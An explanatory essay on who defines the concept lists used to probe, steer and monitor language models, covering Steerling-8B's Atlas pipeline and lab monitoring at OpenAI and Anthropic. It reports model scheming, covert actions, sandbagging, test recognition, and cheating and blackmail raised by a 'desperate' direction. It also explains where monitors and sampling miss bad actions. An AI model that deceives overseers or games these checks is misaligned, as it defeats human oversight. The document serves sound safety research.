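# Who chooses the concept vocabulary used to steer and monitor AI systems, and how it fails

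## What a concept vocabulary is and how it acts on an AI system

A concept vocabulary is the list of named concepts, with their definitions, that a system uses to steer or monitor an AI model. Typical entries are "deception", "toxicity" and "cyber misuse". Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use these lists to catch dangerous requests and to strengthen or weaken particular behaviours. The lists vary widely in size. The Anthropic research that introduced "persona vectors" centred on three traits, while the developer of Steerling-8B gave the model a library of 33,732 concepts.

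Someone has to choose each concept on the list, define it and decide what happens when the system detects it. It is easier to see where those decisions enter after learning how developers connect a word like "deception" to the numbers inside an AI system.

### Activations and directions

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called an activation, which is usually thousands of numbers long. One can picture an activation as a point in a space with a dimension for each number.

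A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in the space, so that texts involving the concept lie further along it than texts that do not. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak version, in which some concepts are approximately directions, from a strong one, in which all or nearly all are. The weak version is enough to justify building a detector for one concept, and there is plenty of evidence for it. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) successfully steered a small Llama model toward about 95% of 512 concepts, which ranged from moods to a fear of marriage. Only the strong version would suggest that a long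 enough list of directions could cover everything a model represents, and *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) notes exceptions to it.

### Probes and steering

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and estimates whether a named concept is present. The simplest kind is one line of arithmetic:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation and w is a list of weights of the same length. The expression w·h is the sum of each number in w times the matching number in h. The constant b shifts that sum up or down. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts any number x to one between 0 and 1, so p works as an estimated probability that the concept is present. To find w and b, developers collect texts with and without the concept and run them through the model. An algorithm then adjusts w and b until p is high for the texts with the concept and low for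 those without it.

Steering changes the activation while the model runs:

h' = h + a·v

The direction for the concept is v, and a is a number that sets the strength. A positive a strengthens the concept and a negative a weakens it. The model then continues computing from h' instead of h.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and a "deception" probe had w = (1.5, −1) and b = −1. A text with h = (2, 1) scores 1.5×2 − 1×1 − 1 = 1, which the sigmoid turns into p ≈ 0.73. A second text with h = (0.5, 2) scores −2.25, so p ≈ 0.10. A developer who flags everything above 0.5 catches only the first text, while one who sets the threshold at 0.8 catches neither. Steering the first text with v = (1, 0) and a = −1 changes its activation to (1, 1), which lowers its score to −0.5 and p to about 0.38.

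In this example w and v point in different directions, and they can in real models too. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* reports that the vector that detects a concept can be very different from the vector that steers it. A single concept in a vocabulary may therefore have two different vectors, and evidence that one works is not evidence that the other does.

### Sparse autoencoders and hazard taxonomies

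Unlike a probe, which starts from a concept somebody has already named, a sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into many features without being told in advance what to look for. Its encoder turns each activation into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder reconstructs an approximation of the activation from the rest. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and heavy use of features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active at any one token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, others to deception or sycophancy. Researchers name the features afterwards, typically by giving a language model the texts on which a feature is most active and asking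 for a description, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*. They argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones, where simpler methods have beaten them. People still have to choose, after training, which few of the millions of features to watch, and judge whether the proposed names fit.

A hazard taxonomy is a list of categories of harmful content or use, and applying it requires no access to a model's activations. A classifier, often itself a language model, takes a user's input or the model's output and identifies which categories apply. The taxonomy in *SingGuard* (2026) has 8 broad dimensions, 27 categories and more than 80 specific risk types, with one dimension for politically sensitive content and another for animal abuse. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) adopts an existing taxonomy, arguing that a new one could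 introduce biases of its own. Both systems let an operator add or drop categories during use. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a classifier that goes further by taking a developer's own written policy as input, which moves the job of writing the vocabulary from the classifier's maker to whoever deploys it.

### From a word to a direction: persona vectors

Anthropic's persona vectors, from August 2025, are a good example. Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic and several other institutions built an automated pipeline that turns a character trait's name and a short description into a direction. *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, an account from the training company DeepLearning.AI, describes the steps.

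For the trait "evil", the description referred to behaviour that reflects clear, harmful intent toward others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the trait's name and description to write pairs of opposed system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins. One pair described the model as an evil AI in one prompt and a helpful AI in the other. Claude also wrote 40 neutral questions, including one about how to treat animals. The model under study, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, then produced ten responses to each question under each prompt. Under the evil prompt it might answer that animals should suffer and die, and under the helpful one that people should treat them kindly.

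Not every response makes a usable example, since a model told to be evil may answer blandly or fall into nonsense. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, who built on the method, had a separate judge model score each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and kept only those that passed on both. The rest is subtraction:

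v = (average activation over responses with the trait) − (average activation over responses with its opposite)

If the evil responses averaged (3, 1) in the two-number space above and the helpful ones (1, 1), v would be (2, 0). Whatever both groups share, such as the language or the subject matter, cancels out.

Chen and colleagues compared a model's activations with v to estimate how strongly a prompt had brought out the trait. They also used v to screen training data for material likely to increase the trait. Subtracting v while the model was writing reduced the trait but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

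### The four choices behind an entry

Because the pipeline runs automatically once it starts, the choices made beforehand are fairly easy to identify. People had to choose the concept, its definition, the examples, the threshold and the response, or leave those choices to another model.

Chen and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, later called these traits standard failure modes of language models, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues kept evil and sycophancy for their relevance to safety. These are reasons to include the traits, but they do little to explain why others were left out. Zeng and colleagues chose their own 53 traits on stated principles that required each area to mix desirable and undesirable behaviour and each trait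 to have a basis in outside literature. For a model acting as a clinician, their list includes "premature reassurance" and "over-pathologizing", which a list of general failure modes would probably miss. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, wanted to help people design chatbots for emotional support, so they chose five dimensions that a user might want, such as empathy and funniness, and added sycophancy, hallucination and toxicity as warnings.

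A model's refusals can also make it harder to add a concept to the vocabulary. When Zeng and colleagues put the word "evil" in the system prompt of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the model refused to write the examples, so the standard method had nothing to average. They had to transfer a vector from a specially trained variant.

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) follows a protocol in which a human writes the definition of a concept and a language model writes all the prompts and questions. Most of the human input is therefore in the few sentences of the definition, so their wording matters. *Steering at the Source* (2026) prints definitions for several personas. Its definition of "evil" involves harm to humans out of malice and hatred, so a strict reading would exclude cruelty to animals and harm done from indifference. It defines "hallucination" as fabrication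 "in order to appear more knowledgeable, confident, or authoritative". A model that merely repeats an error from its training data has no such motive, but most people in the field would say that it hallucinated.

Definitions also differ in how specific they are. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines "autonomy" at three levels: the general attitude, its expression through self-directed choice, and the use of the word "self-authored". Anyone can check whether a text contains "self-authored", but the word's presence doesn't establish that the text expresses autonomy.

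The direction found for a concept depends on the examples used to find it. For "empathy", Karny and colleagues used prompts written by Claude Haiku 3.5. The positive prompt is an instruction to show deep understanding, compassion and attention to the person's emotional experience. The opposite prompt is an instruction to be detached, focus only on facts and dismiss the person's feelings as irrelevant. The resulting direction runs from cold factuality to warmth. If the opposite had been mockery, the direction would probably have been different but still called "empathy", and a dry but accurate answer to someone who has just lost a job might have scored higher on it.

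Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that several ways of drawing out the same persona each gave a working direction, and that each direction captured a different facet of the persona. Robertson and colleagues found that for some concepts the direction shifts from one question to the next, so the average is a poor compromise between the directions for individual questions.

A probe outputs a score, and someone must choose the threshold for flagging a request and what happens next. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for cyber-attack requests. The team set the threshold by weighing missed attacks against false alarms, giving the most weight to false alarms on harmless, unrelated traffic. That weighting is a judgement about whom to inconvenience, and it can't be inferred from the name "cyber misuse". The team also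 tested a version with two thresholds, in which the probe's classification stands if the score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one. A language model decides the cases in between, which were about 8% of the total in one configuration.

Once an input has been categorized, the system has to act on it. *SHIELD* (2025), a safety layer for models that handle images and text, ties each category to an action. Hate speech leads to a refusal, misinformation leads to a redirection toward safe educational content, and if an input falls under both, the stricter action applies. A developer could make the system treat its users quite differently by changing only the actions and keeping every category and definition.

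### Two definitions of "deception"

In everyday speech "deception" can mean stating a falsehood or intending to mislead. Often the two go together, but they come apart in ordinary cases:

| Case | States a falsehood | Intends to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives a wrong date that it learned from faulty data | Yes | No |
| A model lists only a car's good points, all true, to hide a fault | No | Yes |
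| A model writes a villain's false alibi for a story the user requested | Yes | No |
| A model reports that a file is safe after deleting it, to avoid blame | Yes | Yes |

Someone who defines lying as "stating a falsehood" needs examples sorted by truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a probe trained on such examples, which are simple true and false factual statements and their negations. None of these statements is an attempt to deceive, so the probe can't learn about intent from them.

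For "intending to mislead", the examples have to keep the statement the same and vary the intention. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the opening of a sentence about the blue whale twice, once with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once with an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. It discards the last five tokens of each response, so the probe has no access to whether the sentence turns out true. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) calls instruction pairs like this the standard training data for deception probes. Because the statement is worded the same in both halves of the pair, the probe can learn only some effect of the instruction, not the truth of the sentence. Whether that effect amounts to an intention to mislead remains an open question.

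*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception more strictly, requiring both a deliberate attempt and an effort to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. Neither set of examples above would suffice for this definition, because a labeller would first have to establish what the model believes.

Even "intending to mislead" covers many kinds of deception. Natarajan and colleagues took 16 from a 1991 taxonomy, including bluffs, white lies and concealment, and made a separate prompt pair for each. The choice of pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in their probes' performance, and they advise organisations to decide which kinds concern them before building a detector. Developers do not always distinguish deception from lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* points out that some probes presented as deception probes are, in effect, trained to detect lies.

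## How one company built a vocabulary of 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs, a company that builds language models whose workings people can inspect, released Steerling-8B in February 2026. The company trained the model from the start to compute with named concepts, whereas researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders to look for concepts in a finished model. Guide Labs therefore needed a list of concepts, and a huge amount of text labelled with them, before training began. It produced both with a pipeline called Atlas.

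Few developers have described in so much detail how they built a concept vocabulary. Monson, Azim and Adebayo (2025) gave the first account in *Atlas*, and the company's technical paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, gives a fuller one. In both, the company is describing its own product, and the test results also come from the company.

### Who or what made each choice

In most steps, the team set a rule and a model made the individual decisions. The model was usually Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, a freely downloadable language model from the French company Mistral AI.

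| Step | Result | What the team decided | What a model decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 6.6 million documents | Which collections to use, in roughly equal shares | Which web pages were good enough (an earlier filter) |
| Splitting | 44 million chunks | Chunk length: 150 tokens for most text, 256 for mathematics and code | Nothing |
| Tagging | About 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct | The fields to fill in for each kind of text | Every tag (Mistral) |
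| Clustering | 80,000 clusters | The number of clusters | Which tags are similar (an embedding model) |
| Filtering | 62,557 clusters left, 17,443 gone | The minimum coherence scores | Each cluster's scores (Mistral) |
| Naming | A label and a one-sentence description for each cluster | The format and the prompt | Every name (Mistral) |
| Merging | About 33,600 concepts | How similar two concepts must be | Which ones are that similar, and the new names |

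A chunk is a run of consecutive sentences long enough to hold about one idea. Mistral filled in a form for each chunk. The form for web text had fields for the main topic, purpose, tone and minor topics, while the form for mathematics covered features such as proof technique and notation. A passage about catching rare Pokémon got the tags "gaming", "how-to", "neutral" and "random-generation", among others.

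The team wanted as many tags as possible at this stage because later steps could remove duplicates but could not recover a missing concept. This is a sensible precaution against omission, where the vocabulary has no term for the thing that matters, but it only works within the fields on the form. No field for web text records whether a passage is true or whom it might harm.

The company chose Mistral largely for its reliability. Microsoft's Phi models followed the format but got stuck in repetitive loops, and Qwen2.5-7B wrote better tags but often filled in the wrong number of fields. With 44 million chunks to tag, a 1% rate of malformed answers would have spoiled about 440,000 of them.

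An embedding model turned each distinct tag into a list of 768 numbers, with similar meanings getting similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then grouped the tags into a set number of clusters. The team tried nine cluster counts from 100 to 100,000. Mistral scored samples of tags from each cluster for coherence on a scale from 1 to 10, and the scores levelled off somewhere between 40,000 and 80,000 clusters. The team chose 80,000, though 40,000 would also have been defensible and would have produced a coarser vocabulary.

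A cluster survived if the tags at its centre scored at least 9, a random selection at least 8 and those at its edge at least 7. The technical paper gives an example of a cluster that failed, which contained "karrablast", "karol", "kadare" and "kalendar", words with little in common except their spelling. Removing that cluster was reasonable, but more than a fifth of all clusters failed, and the paper doesn't break them down by subject, so it is hard to know whether the filter removed only junk. Mistral might also have given low coherence scores to slang, or to an idea that cuts across several fields.

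Merging similar concepts removed almost half of those that remained. The team linked each concept to its nearest neighbours, grouped those above a similarity threshold, and had a language model write one name for each group. It did this three times, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 and then 0.85. In the paper's example, "Machine Learning Foundations" and "Applied Machine Learning" become "Machine Learning Methods & Applications". This merge hardly matters to a reader browsing topics, but if the same procedure had merged manipulation with persuasion, it would matter a good deal to a developer watching for manipulation.

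Some of the resulting matches are loose. Monson and colleagues give the example of a passage about a Sumerian myth in which a farmer and a god compete to marry the goddess Inanna. Mistral tagged it "goddess-suitors", and the pipeline filed that tag under "Divine Feminine Figures", although both suitors are male.

### From the library to a labelled corpus

Labelling the whole training corpus with Mistral would have been slow, so the team trained a smaller classifier on about 2.3 million chunks and used it to label some 11 billion. The training examples recorded only which concepts a chunk had, not which ones it lacked, so the usual accuracy measures would have counted some correct labels as errors, and the team relied on ratings instead.

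Mistral also gave these ratings, scoring how strongly a concept was present in a chunk from 1 to 5. The team counted a 2 as a success, but the instructions define 2 as "weakly present/tangentially related", so the high success rates are easy to misread. Of the concept labels derived from Mistral's own tags, 98% passed, with an average score of 3.50. The classifier's labels on text it had not seen averaged 2.94, just under the score for "moderately present". Monson and colleagues had earlier reported scores mostly between 3.5 and 4.3, but for chunks used to train the classifier. The 2.94 average is more relevant because Steerling-8B learned from the classifier's labels.

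One model, Mistral, therefore wrote the tags, scored the clusters, named them and graded the results. If Mistral mislabels a topic when tagging, it will probably make the same mistake when grading. The team compared Mistral's ratings with those of human annotators on samples of 50 chunks, and the humans were about 0.4 points more generous. This suggests that it did not grade too leniently, though samples this small can't show much about rare concepts.

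### The lists the team wrote itself

About 33,606 of the 33,732 entries are content concepts, mined from text by clustering. The team wrote the rest in advance, in three lists: roughly 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 that it calls alignment-relevant. For each chunk of text, a language model then picked the labels that applied from each list.

The eight alignment-relevant labels probably matter most to anyone hoping to monitor a model for dangerous behaviour. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives their number but doesn't name them, and the company's posts about Atlas and Steerling-8B don't name them either. An outsider reading these sources can't tell whether "deception" is on the list or how the team defined it.

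The mined concepts are unlikely to fill the gap. They mostly describe what a text is about, and texts about deception are seldom deceptive. A report of a fraud trial would get a tag for fraud, while a dishonest vitamin advertisement would more likely get tags for nutrition and a persuasive tone.

A mined concept is in the library because Mistral wrote enough similar tags to form a coherent cluster. Guide Labs chose the labels on the short lists itself, and the paper gives no reasons for the individual choices. Those labels can also be applied on thin evidence. In the paper's example, "Alice likes ice cream" is labelled "Female" and "Dessert", although only the name supports "Female".

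Guide Labs fixed all of these lists before training began. The paper's conclusion treats this as a first attempt and says people should eventually be able to define, audit and extend the vocabularies models use to explain themselves.

### Does the library mirror the corpus?

The team arranged its concepts under the Library of Congress Classification, which libraries use to shelve books. Science accounts for 38% of them, technology and the social sciences for 15% each, and medicine for 8%. Every other class, including law and education, has fewer. Analysis, geometry and algebra together have more than 3,700 concepts.

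*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* says this distribution reflects the training corpus "rather than an editorial choice about which domains matter". That is right in the narrow sense that nobody at the company seems to have decided science should have 38%, but the figure depends heavily on other choices the team made.

The first was the sample of 6.6 million documents, which the team balanced across a handful of categories (five in the technical paper, six in the earlier account), so mathematics made up roughly a sixth to a fifth of it. In the corpus that Steerling-8B trained on, the two dedicated mathematics collections supplied about 0.3% of documents and 2% of tokens. Web text supplied about 84% of tokens, nearly half of it rewritten by a model as questions and answers. The sample's web text came from a different collection than the corpus's. The sample therefore did not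 represent the corpus, but the paper describes it as a "substrate for concept extraction", which is a good reason to include plenty of technical writing.

The way tags were counted had a similar effect. The clustering algorithm received each distinct tag once, however often Mistral had used it, so a tag on a hundred thousand chunks weighed no more than a tag on one. The number of concepts in a subject therefore depends on how many different tags Mistral wrote for it, and not directly on how much text there was. Mathematics has a large technical vocabulary, and the form for mathematics had fields for methods and structure that would bring out more of it, so a million proofs might produce far more distinct tags than a million celebrity news stories.

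The obvious test would be to rerun Atlas on a sample with the corpus's real proportions. The closest thing Guide Labs has published is a run on a different collection, the educational web pages of FineWeb-Edu. Monson (2026), in *The FineWeb Concept Atlas*, used an improved version of the pipeline with fields for content, tone, type of document and named entities. It produced 16,790 concepts, about half the original 33,732. The two most common were "matter-of-fact", which applied to 84% of chunks, and "Informational", which applied to 80%. Because the corpus, the fields and the pipeline all changed, we can't tell which change made the difference, but much the same method can produce quite a different vocabulary.

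Oversampling technical text is a reasonable way to get detailed technical concepts, but it is an editorial choice. A developer who wanted to monitor family disputes or local politics might have chosen differently.

### Known concepts, unknown concepts and the residual

Steerling-8B belongs to a family called concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced for classification in 2020. Such a model first estimates which concepts are present in its input and then computes its answer from those estimates, so a person can read them or change them. No fixed list covers everything in language, however, so Guide Labs split the model's final activation into three parts:

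h = k + u + r

Here h is the activation from which the model predicts a token. Each of the 33,732 known concepts has a label and its own direction, and k is the sum of those directions, weighted by the model's estimate that each concept is present. The part u is the same kind of sum for 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels. The residual r is whatever is left over.

Because r is defined as h − k − u, the three parts always add up to h exactly, so the company can trace any prediction to its parts without approximation. But the equation would also hold for a model that ignored its concepts and left everything in r, so Guide Labs had to train the model to use them. It penalised errors in detecting the known concepts, trained u to match what those concepts left out, and switched off r at random during training so that the model would not rely on it.

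To see how well this worked, the team looked at the score that the model gives to a candidate token, which is also a sum of three terms. Call them K, U and R. The measure is

concept contribution = (|K| + |U|) / (|K| + |U| + |R|)

and for the finished model it averages 0.876. That is the share for the known and unknown concepts together. The paper gives no separate figure for the known ones, so it leaves open how much of a typical prediction passes through the vocabulary that Atlas built. Terms of size 6, 1 and 1 give a contribution of 0.875, and so do terms of size 1, 6 and 1, but in the second case the named concepts do very little.

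The measure also ignores signs. If K were +4, U were −4 and R were +1, the contribution would be 0.89, even though K and U cancel and the residual alone determines the score. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the residual from the released model had only a small effect on several standard benchmarks, which is some evidence against this happening on a large scale.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design that had no residual term, r, in its equation, so every prediction had to go through concepts. When the team later compared the two designs in a smaller model, removing the residual lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from about 0.36 to 0.31, and the company kept the residual.

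The unknown concepts are a catch-all category three times as long as the named list. People can name them only afterwards, by looking at the tokens each one promotes. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports finding concepts for British spelling, typing errors and "you" in six languages. These regularities are real, but Atlas supplied no labels for them. On a coherence score computed from the model, unknown concepts mostly fell between 0.20 and 0.30, against 0.35 to 0.45 for known ones. If the vocabulary missed something important, a developer would have to look for it among the unknown concepts, without a label to search for.

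### The human study

A language model can give a fluent name to almost anything, including a meaningless cluster. The team therefore checked whether people could recognise the concepts, using lists of words that are unusually common in text with a given label:

lift = P(word | concept) / P(word)

If "landlord" made up 1% of the words in chunks about tenancy law and 0.01% of words overall, its lift would be 100, and it would be near the top of the list.

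In the first phase, nine people looked at such lists for 100 concepts without seeing Mistral's names. They wrote their own names for the concepts and rated how clearly the words formed a single concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of the 303 responses, a borderline one in 27%, and incoherent or noisy words in 17%. They agreed with each other only moderately.

In the second phase, which covered 34 concepts, eight people rated how well several names fitted the same lists, without knowing where the names came from.

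| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.98 |
| A person in the first phase | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the library classification | 2.08 |
| A deliberately generic filler | 1.62 |

In head-to-head comparisons, Mistral's name for a word list beat a person's with probability 0.62 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.66). The raters gave the wrong names low scores, so they were not simply approving anything plausible. This is decent evidence that Mistral names word lists at least as well as people do in a short exercise.

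The study shows much less about the library as a whole. The 34 concepts are about a thousandth of the total, and the sample took ten concepts from each large branch of the classification, so science had the same weight as far smaller subjects. The study was therefore too small and too evenly spread to estimate how much of the whole library is noise, though a rate of 17% would mean more than 5,000 entries. Some lists may also have looked like noise only because the annotators didn't know the field. The paper acknowledges that the study validates the naming method, not each concept, and that particular uses may need their own audits.

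More important for monitoring, the raters judged names against lists of words, without reading passages to check whether the names applied. They also did not say whether they would want to use these concepts to assess a model, although the team had made that one of its five requirements for a good library.

The company nevertheless used the study to justify having Mistral run a related test. For a sample of concepts, Mistral compared each label with the tokens that the concept's direction promotes in Steerling-8B, and the average score was 3.77 out of 5. The test prompt described each label as "human-assigned", although Mistral had written most of them.

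### Could the model only look interpretable?

A model trained to match concept labels may learn to produce the right labels even if they don't accurately describe what it does. The direction for a concept might also encode other information, or the model might do its important computation elsewhere. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* acknowledges the first problem, known as concept leakage, and gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Changing that concept would alter the output just as the arithmetic predicts, but the label would not explain why.

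Guide Labs has several replies. The concepts are part of the calculation that produces each token, whereas a probe only reads activations. The match between labels and promoted tokens is also informative, because its score first reached 3.73 before a later round of training, and no training objective had directly linked the two by then. Guide Labs reports that the released model detects known concepts with an AUC of 96.2%, meaning that a random chunk with a given label scores higher than a random chunk without it about 96% of the time. But the reference labels come from the Atlas pipeline, so the figure measures agreement with the pipeline and would not expose a mistake that the model and the pipeline share.

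Intervening on the concepts is a harder test. If the model really uses a concept, then adding its direction should change what the model writes. The team tried this with 72 random concepts and had Mistral score the results from 0 to 2:

| Method | Concept present | Quality of text |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 |
| Adding the concept's direction | 1.072 | 0.972 |
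| The same, after further training | 1.247 | 1.064 |

The first three rows are for the model after its main training run. Adding the direction worked slightly better than asking for the concept in words, but it reduced quality considerably. About a third of the concepts, generally rarer ones, never activated at any strength. The objection had some force for those concepts, because they were in the vocabulary but did not work as controls.

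The team's explanation was that it had trained the model without any added directions. It then ran four short training phases in which it added directions and taught the model to activate the matching concept and write words associated with it. The scores rose, as the last row shows. The extra training makes Steerling-8B more useful, but the new scores are a weaker answer to the objection because the team had trained the model on the behaviour it was testing.

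### Suppressing concepts

*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) demonstrates both adding and suppressing a concept, using concept 12348, "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations". Adding it shifts the model's response toward tenancy law when the prompt is about things to do before starting. Suppressing it is meant to stop the model from raising tenancy law when someone asks about a withheld deposit.

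Subtracting a concept's direction to suppress it can promote unrelated tokens, because every concept's direction raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others. Suppose a publishing concept adds 3 to the score for "Penguin" and subtracts 2 from the score for "breakpoints". Subtracting the concept lowers "Penguin" by 3 but raises "breakpoints" by 2, and the model starts writing about software bugs. The team saw this happen with a real publishing concept. It fixed the problem by subtracting only the positive effects and leaving the other tokens' scores unchanged.

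In Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), control through concepts cut the share of harmful responses from 80% to 29% on prompts about weapons, self-harm and similar subjects. The company says this worked better than training a version of LLaMA-8B on 10,000 corrective examples, but the comparison is rough because the two approaches used different models.

The vocabulary is also only partly responsible for the drop to 29%. The team used two techniques. One suppresses the concepts active in a harmful response, so someone has to decide which of those concepts made it harmful. The other copies the whole pattern of concept activations from the sentence "I cannot help with that" onto the prompt. This doesn't require any concept for explosives or self-harm, but it requires knowing beforehand which prompts should be refused. The post doesn't report a refusal rate for harmless prompts,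 so readers can't tell how many ordinary questions about chemistry or medication would also be refused. Guide Labs says that it has only begun to stress-test the method, and that the method's success depends on the quality of the concepts.

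## Who wrote the lists now in use: laboratories, industry bodies and governments

Guide Labs mined most of its vocabulary from text. But most of the lists that developers use to catch dangerous requests and misbehaving models come from groups of people who wrote down what worried them. These people work at AI laboratories, on industry committees and in governments. Their documents describe fairly well what is on each list but explain much less about why it is there.

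### Laboratories

OpenAI monitors the AI agents that work inside the company. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the monitoring system's layers in order: activation probes, a reviewer model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI says the system targets misalignment, meaning behaviour that developers did not intend, and unauthorised actions by agents.

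Those two phrases are too broad to train a probe on, because examples of an agent deleting a file without permission are quite different from examples of an agent lying about having done so. The phrases therefore have to be broken down into a list of narrower concepts, which the company's staff write.

Any such list will miss things, and a team that reviews only what its probes flag can't tell how much. OpenAI reportedly also sends a random 5% of unflagged activity for review. If the probes miss 40 bad actions in a week, a 5% sample would contain about two of them, and multiplying by 20 gives a rough estimate of the total. The method is weak for rare problems. If the probes miss only ten bad actions, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Even when a bad action is sampled, a reviewer looking only for the concepts on the original list could pass it.

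New entries often come from incidents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring of whole trajectories (the full sequence of an agent's actions) before it restored limited access. Trajectory monitoring let a category apply to a series of actions. Categories that apply only to single actions miss cases where an agent does something it should not through steps that each look harmless.

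OpenAI also looks for unlisted failures in ordinary conversations. In January 2026, it described using reasoning models to read users' reactions for signs that an answer had not helped, including signs the users did not know they were giving. This is a sensible way to find such failures, but it works less well for those that users enjoy, such as flattery, or never notice, such as plausible errors. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests for known risks with monitoring and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

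### What OpenAI counted as scheming

OpenAI studied scheming in a joint project with Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. Nobody can observe a secret agenda directly, so the two teams measured "covert actions", which they defined as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information".

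Covert action and scheming overlap, but each covers cases that the other does not. A model that hides a failed test to make its work look better has taken a covert action, though it may have no agenda beyond that task. A scheming model might behave perfectly while it suspected it was being tested, and so take no covert actions.

The choice of measure greatly affected the results. The teams trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about written rules against scheming. The rate of covert actions fell by about 97% in both models, from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. On a separate OpenAI test for deception, built from conversations typical of real use, the same kind of training cut the rate by only a little over half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that the methods differ too much for a direct comparison, and it does not fully know why the second reduction was smaller.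 The models had also become better at recognising tests, which might explain part of the improvement on the first measure.

The written rules also cover borderline cases. When it is unclear whether something counts as a violation, the model should treat it as one. Whoever wrote that rule decided how far the category would extend in practice beyond its definition.

In April 2025 OpenAI added two research categories related to scheming to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the severe risks it tracks. The categories were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, and undermining safeguards. The project with Apollo then supplied tests. Apollo led the evaluations and OpenAI led most of the training, so people outside the company helped make scheming measurable.

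### Anthropic's rules, emotions and priorities

Anthropic's main filter against weapons requests is based on a document the company calls a constitution, which describes in ordinary language what the filter should block and allow. It permits recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model turns the rules into many example conversations, and Anthropic trains classifiers on those. The version from January 2026, Constitutional Classifiers++, adds activation probes in a two-stage arrangement similar to the one Google DeepMind tested for Gemini. Anthropic reported that the system refused 0.05% of production traffic.

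The rules about permitted content define the concept as much as the prohibitions do. Without them, a classifier could learn to flag any mention of toxic chemicals, and it would block questions from chemistry students and farmers.

A second Anthropic list was much less closely tied to any threat. For a study of emotion concepts in April 2026, researchers compiled 171 words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding". They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each emotion, and computed a direction for each word from the model's activations. Strengthening the "desperate" direction made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks and to attempt blackmail in a test scenario. The team suggested monitoring such activations as an early warning.

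Someone starting from a list of dangerous behaviours probably wouldn't have thought of "desperate", which is a good argument for using a broad list. But the words were all English terms for human feelings, and a list compiled this way would miss any internal state that affects a model's behaviour but has no everyday name.

Anthropic has since put more weight on reading activations directly. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their written reasoning is a less reliable guide. The interpretability team is therefore concentrating on misalignment that a model does not put into words and on the causes of unwanted behaviour. Some of its newer tools do not need a fixed list. For example, the natural language autoencoders in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM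 Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describe an activation in free text. Lindsey does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

### The case for letting laboratories choose

Laboratories see the failures first. OpenAI's staff were using the long-running model when it misbehaved, before any government or standards committee could have known the category was needed. Laboratories can also change a list within days.

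The argument also rests on the need for secrecy. Someone who knows exactly what a weapons filter looks for can reword a request until it passes. A similar worry is that models, which are trained on public text, might learn from it how they are monitored.

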